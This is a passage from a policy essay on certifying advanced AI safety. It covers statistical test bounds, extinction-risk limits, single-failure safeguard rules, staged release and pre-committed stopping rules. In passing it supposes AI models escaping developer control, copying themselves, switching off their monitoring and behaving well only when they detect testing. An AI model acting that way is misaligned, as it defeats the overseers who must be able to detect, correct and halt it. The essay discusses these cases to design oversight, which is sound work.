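Levy and Perl use aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour as δ for the brakes. They say a developer can use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples the test needs. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take some 73,000 years at a million a second. The units also don't match, because aviation's figure is per hour and the test measures failures per altered picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second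 takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread picture mattered, the limit per picture would be about 1 in 10¹⁴.

The braking example is a demonstration on paper, and no real system has passed the test at that level. The method also covers only random variation within the chosen conditions, not attackers or unfamiliar situations, which are the main worries with advanced AI.

To certify a limit on extinction risk, a tester would have to measure a lesser failure that could lead to extinction. Suppose the limit for each system is a 2 in 100 million chance of causing extinction per year, and one in a million serious escapes from the developer's control would lead to extinction. Each system could then have one serious escape every 50 years. If one in 1,000 escapes would lead to extinction, the limit becomes one escape every 50,000 years. No test can establish which figure is right, so the certificate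 would still depend on an argument that could be wrong.

Even so, separating the two stages at least helps people who disagree about a system's safety find out whether they disagree about the acceptable risk or about the evidence.

### When no estimate is credible

Russell testified that it is very difficult to put a scientifically reliable percentage on extinction risk from AI, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He thinks developers should have to show that a system's risk is below a set limit before releasing it. Under that rule, a developer with no credible estimate could not release the system. Bostrom would answer that delay also leads to deaths, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

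A regulator can avoid both an indefinite ban and an invented number by using rules that don't require a probability. Engineers already use such rules, and Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. An equivalent rule for AI might be that the failure of any one safeguard must not let a model reach the internet, copy itself or switch off its monitoring. An inspector can test this by disabling each safeguard in turn. Janků and colleagues suggest requiring stricter safeguards as models become more capable.

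A fixed list will miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Releasing a system in stages gives people a chance to notice them while few copies are running and the developer can still withdraw it. A model might go first to a sealed laboratory, then to some of the company's staff, then to a few thousand customers. But each stage gives only limited evidence about the next. If a model completes 30,000 tasks without a serious incident, its failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000, and 300,000 tasks in the next stage could bring 30 incidents. That is tolerable only if people can recover from each one. Staged release can't make an extinction risk safe to test, so it helps only if smaller failures come first.

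Developers also need to write stopping rules before they see the results. A rule might require a halt if a model takes unauthorised action outside its test environment, or if testers can no longer tell whether its good behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested.

The number of tests a system has to pass matters as much as the rule. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time. It would take 14 tests to have a 95% chance of catching that system, and 299 to have the same chance of catching one with a 1% risk. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

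A stopping rule should therefore name someone outside the development team who can order the halt, and state what evidence is needed to restart. Without that condition, the company will be tempted to treat the first plausible explanation of the failure as a solution.
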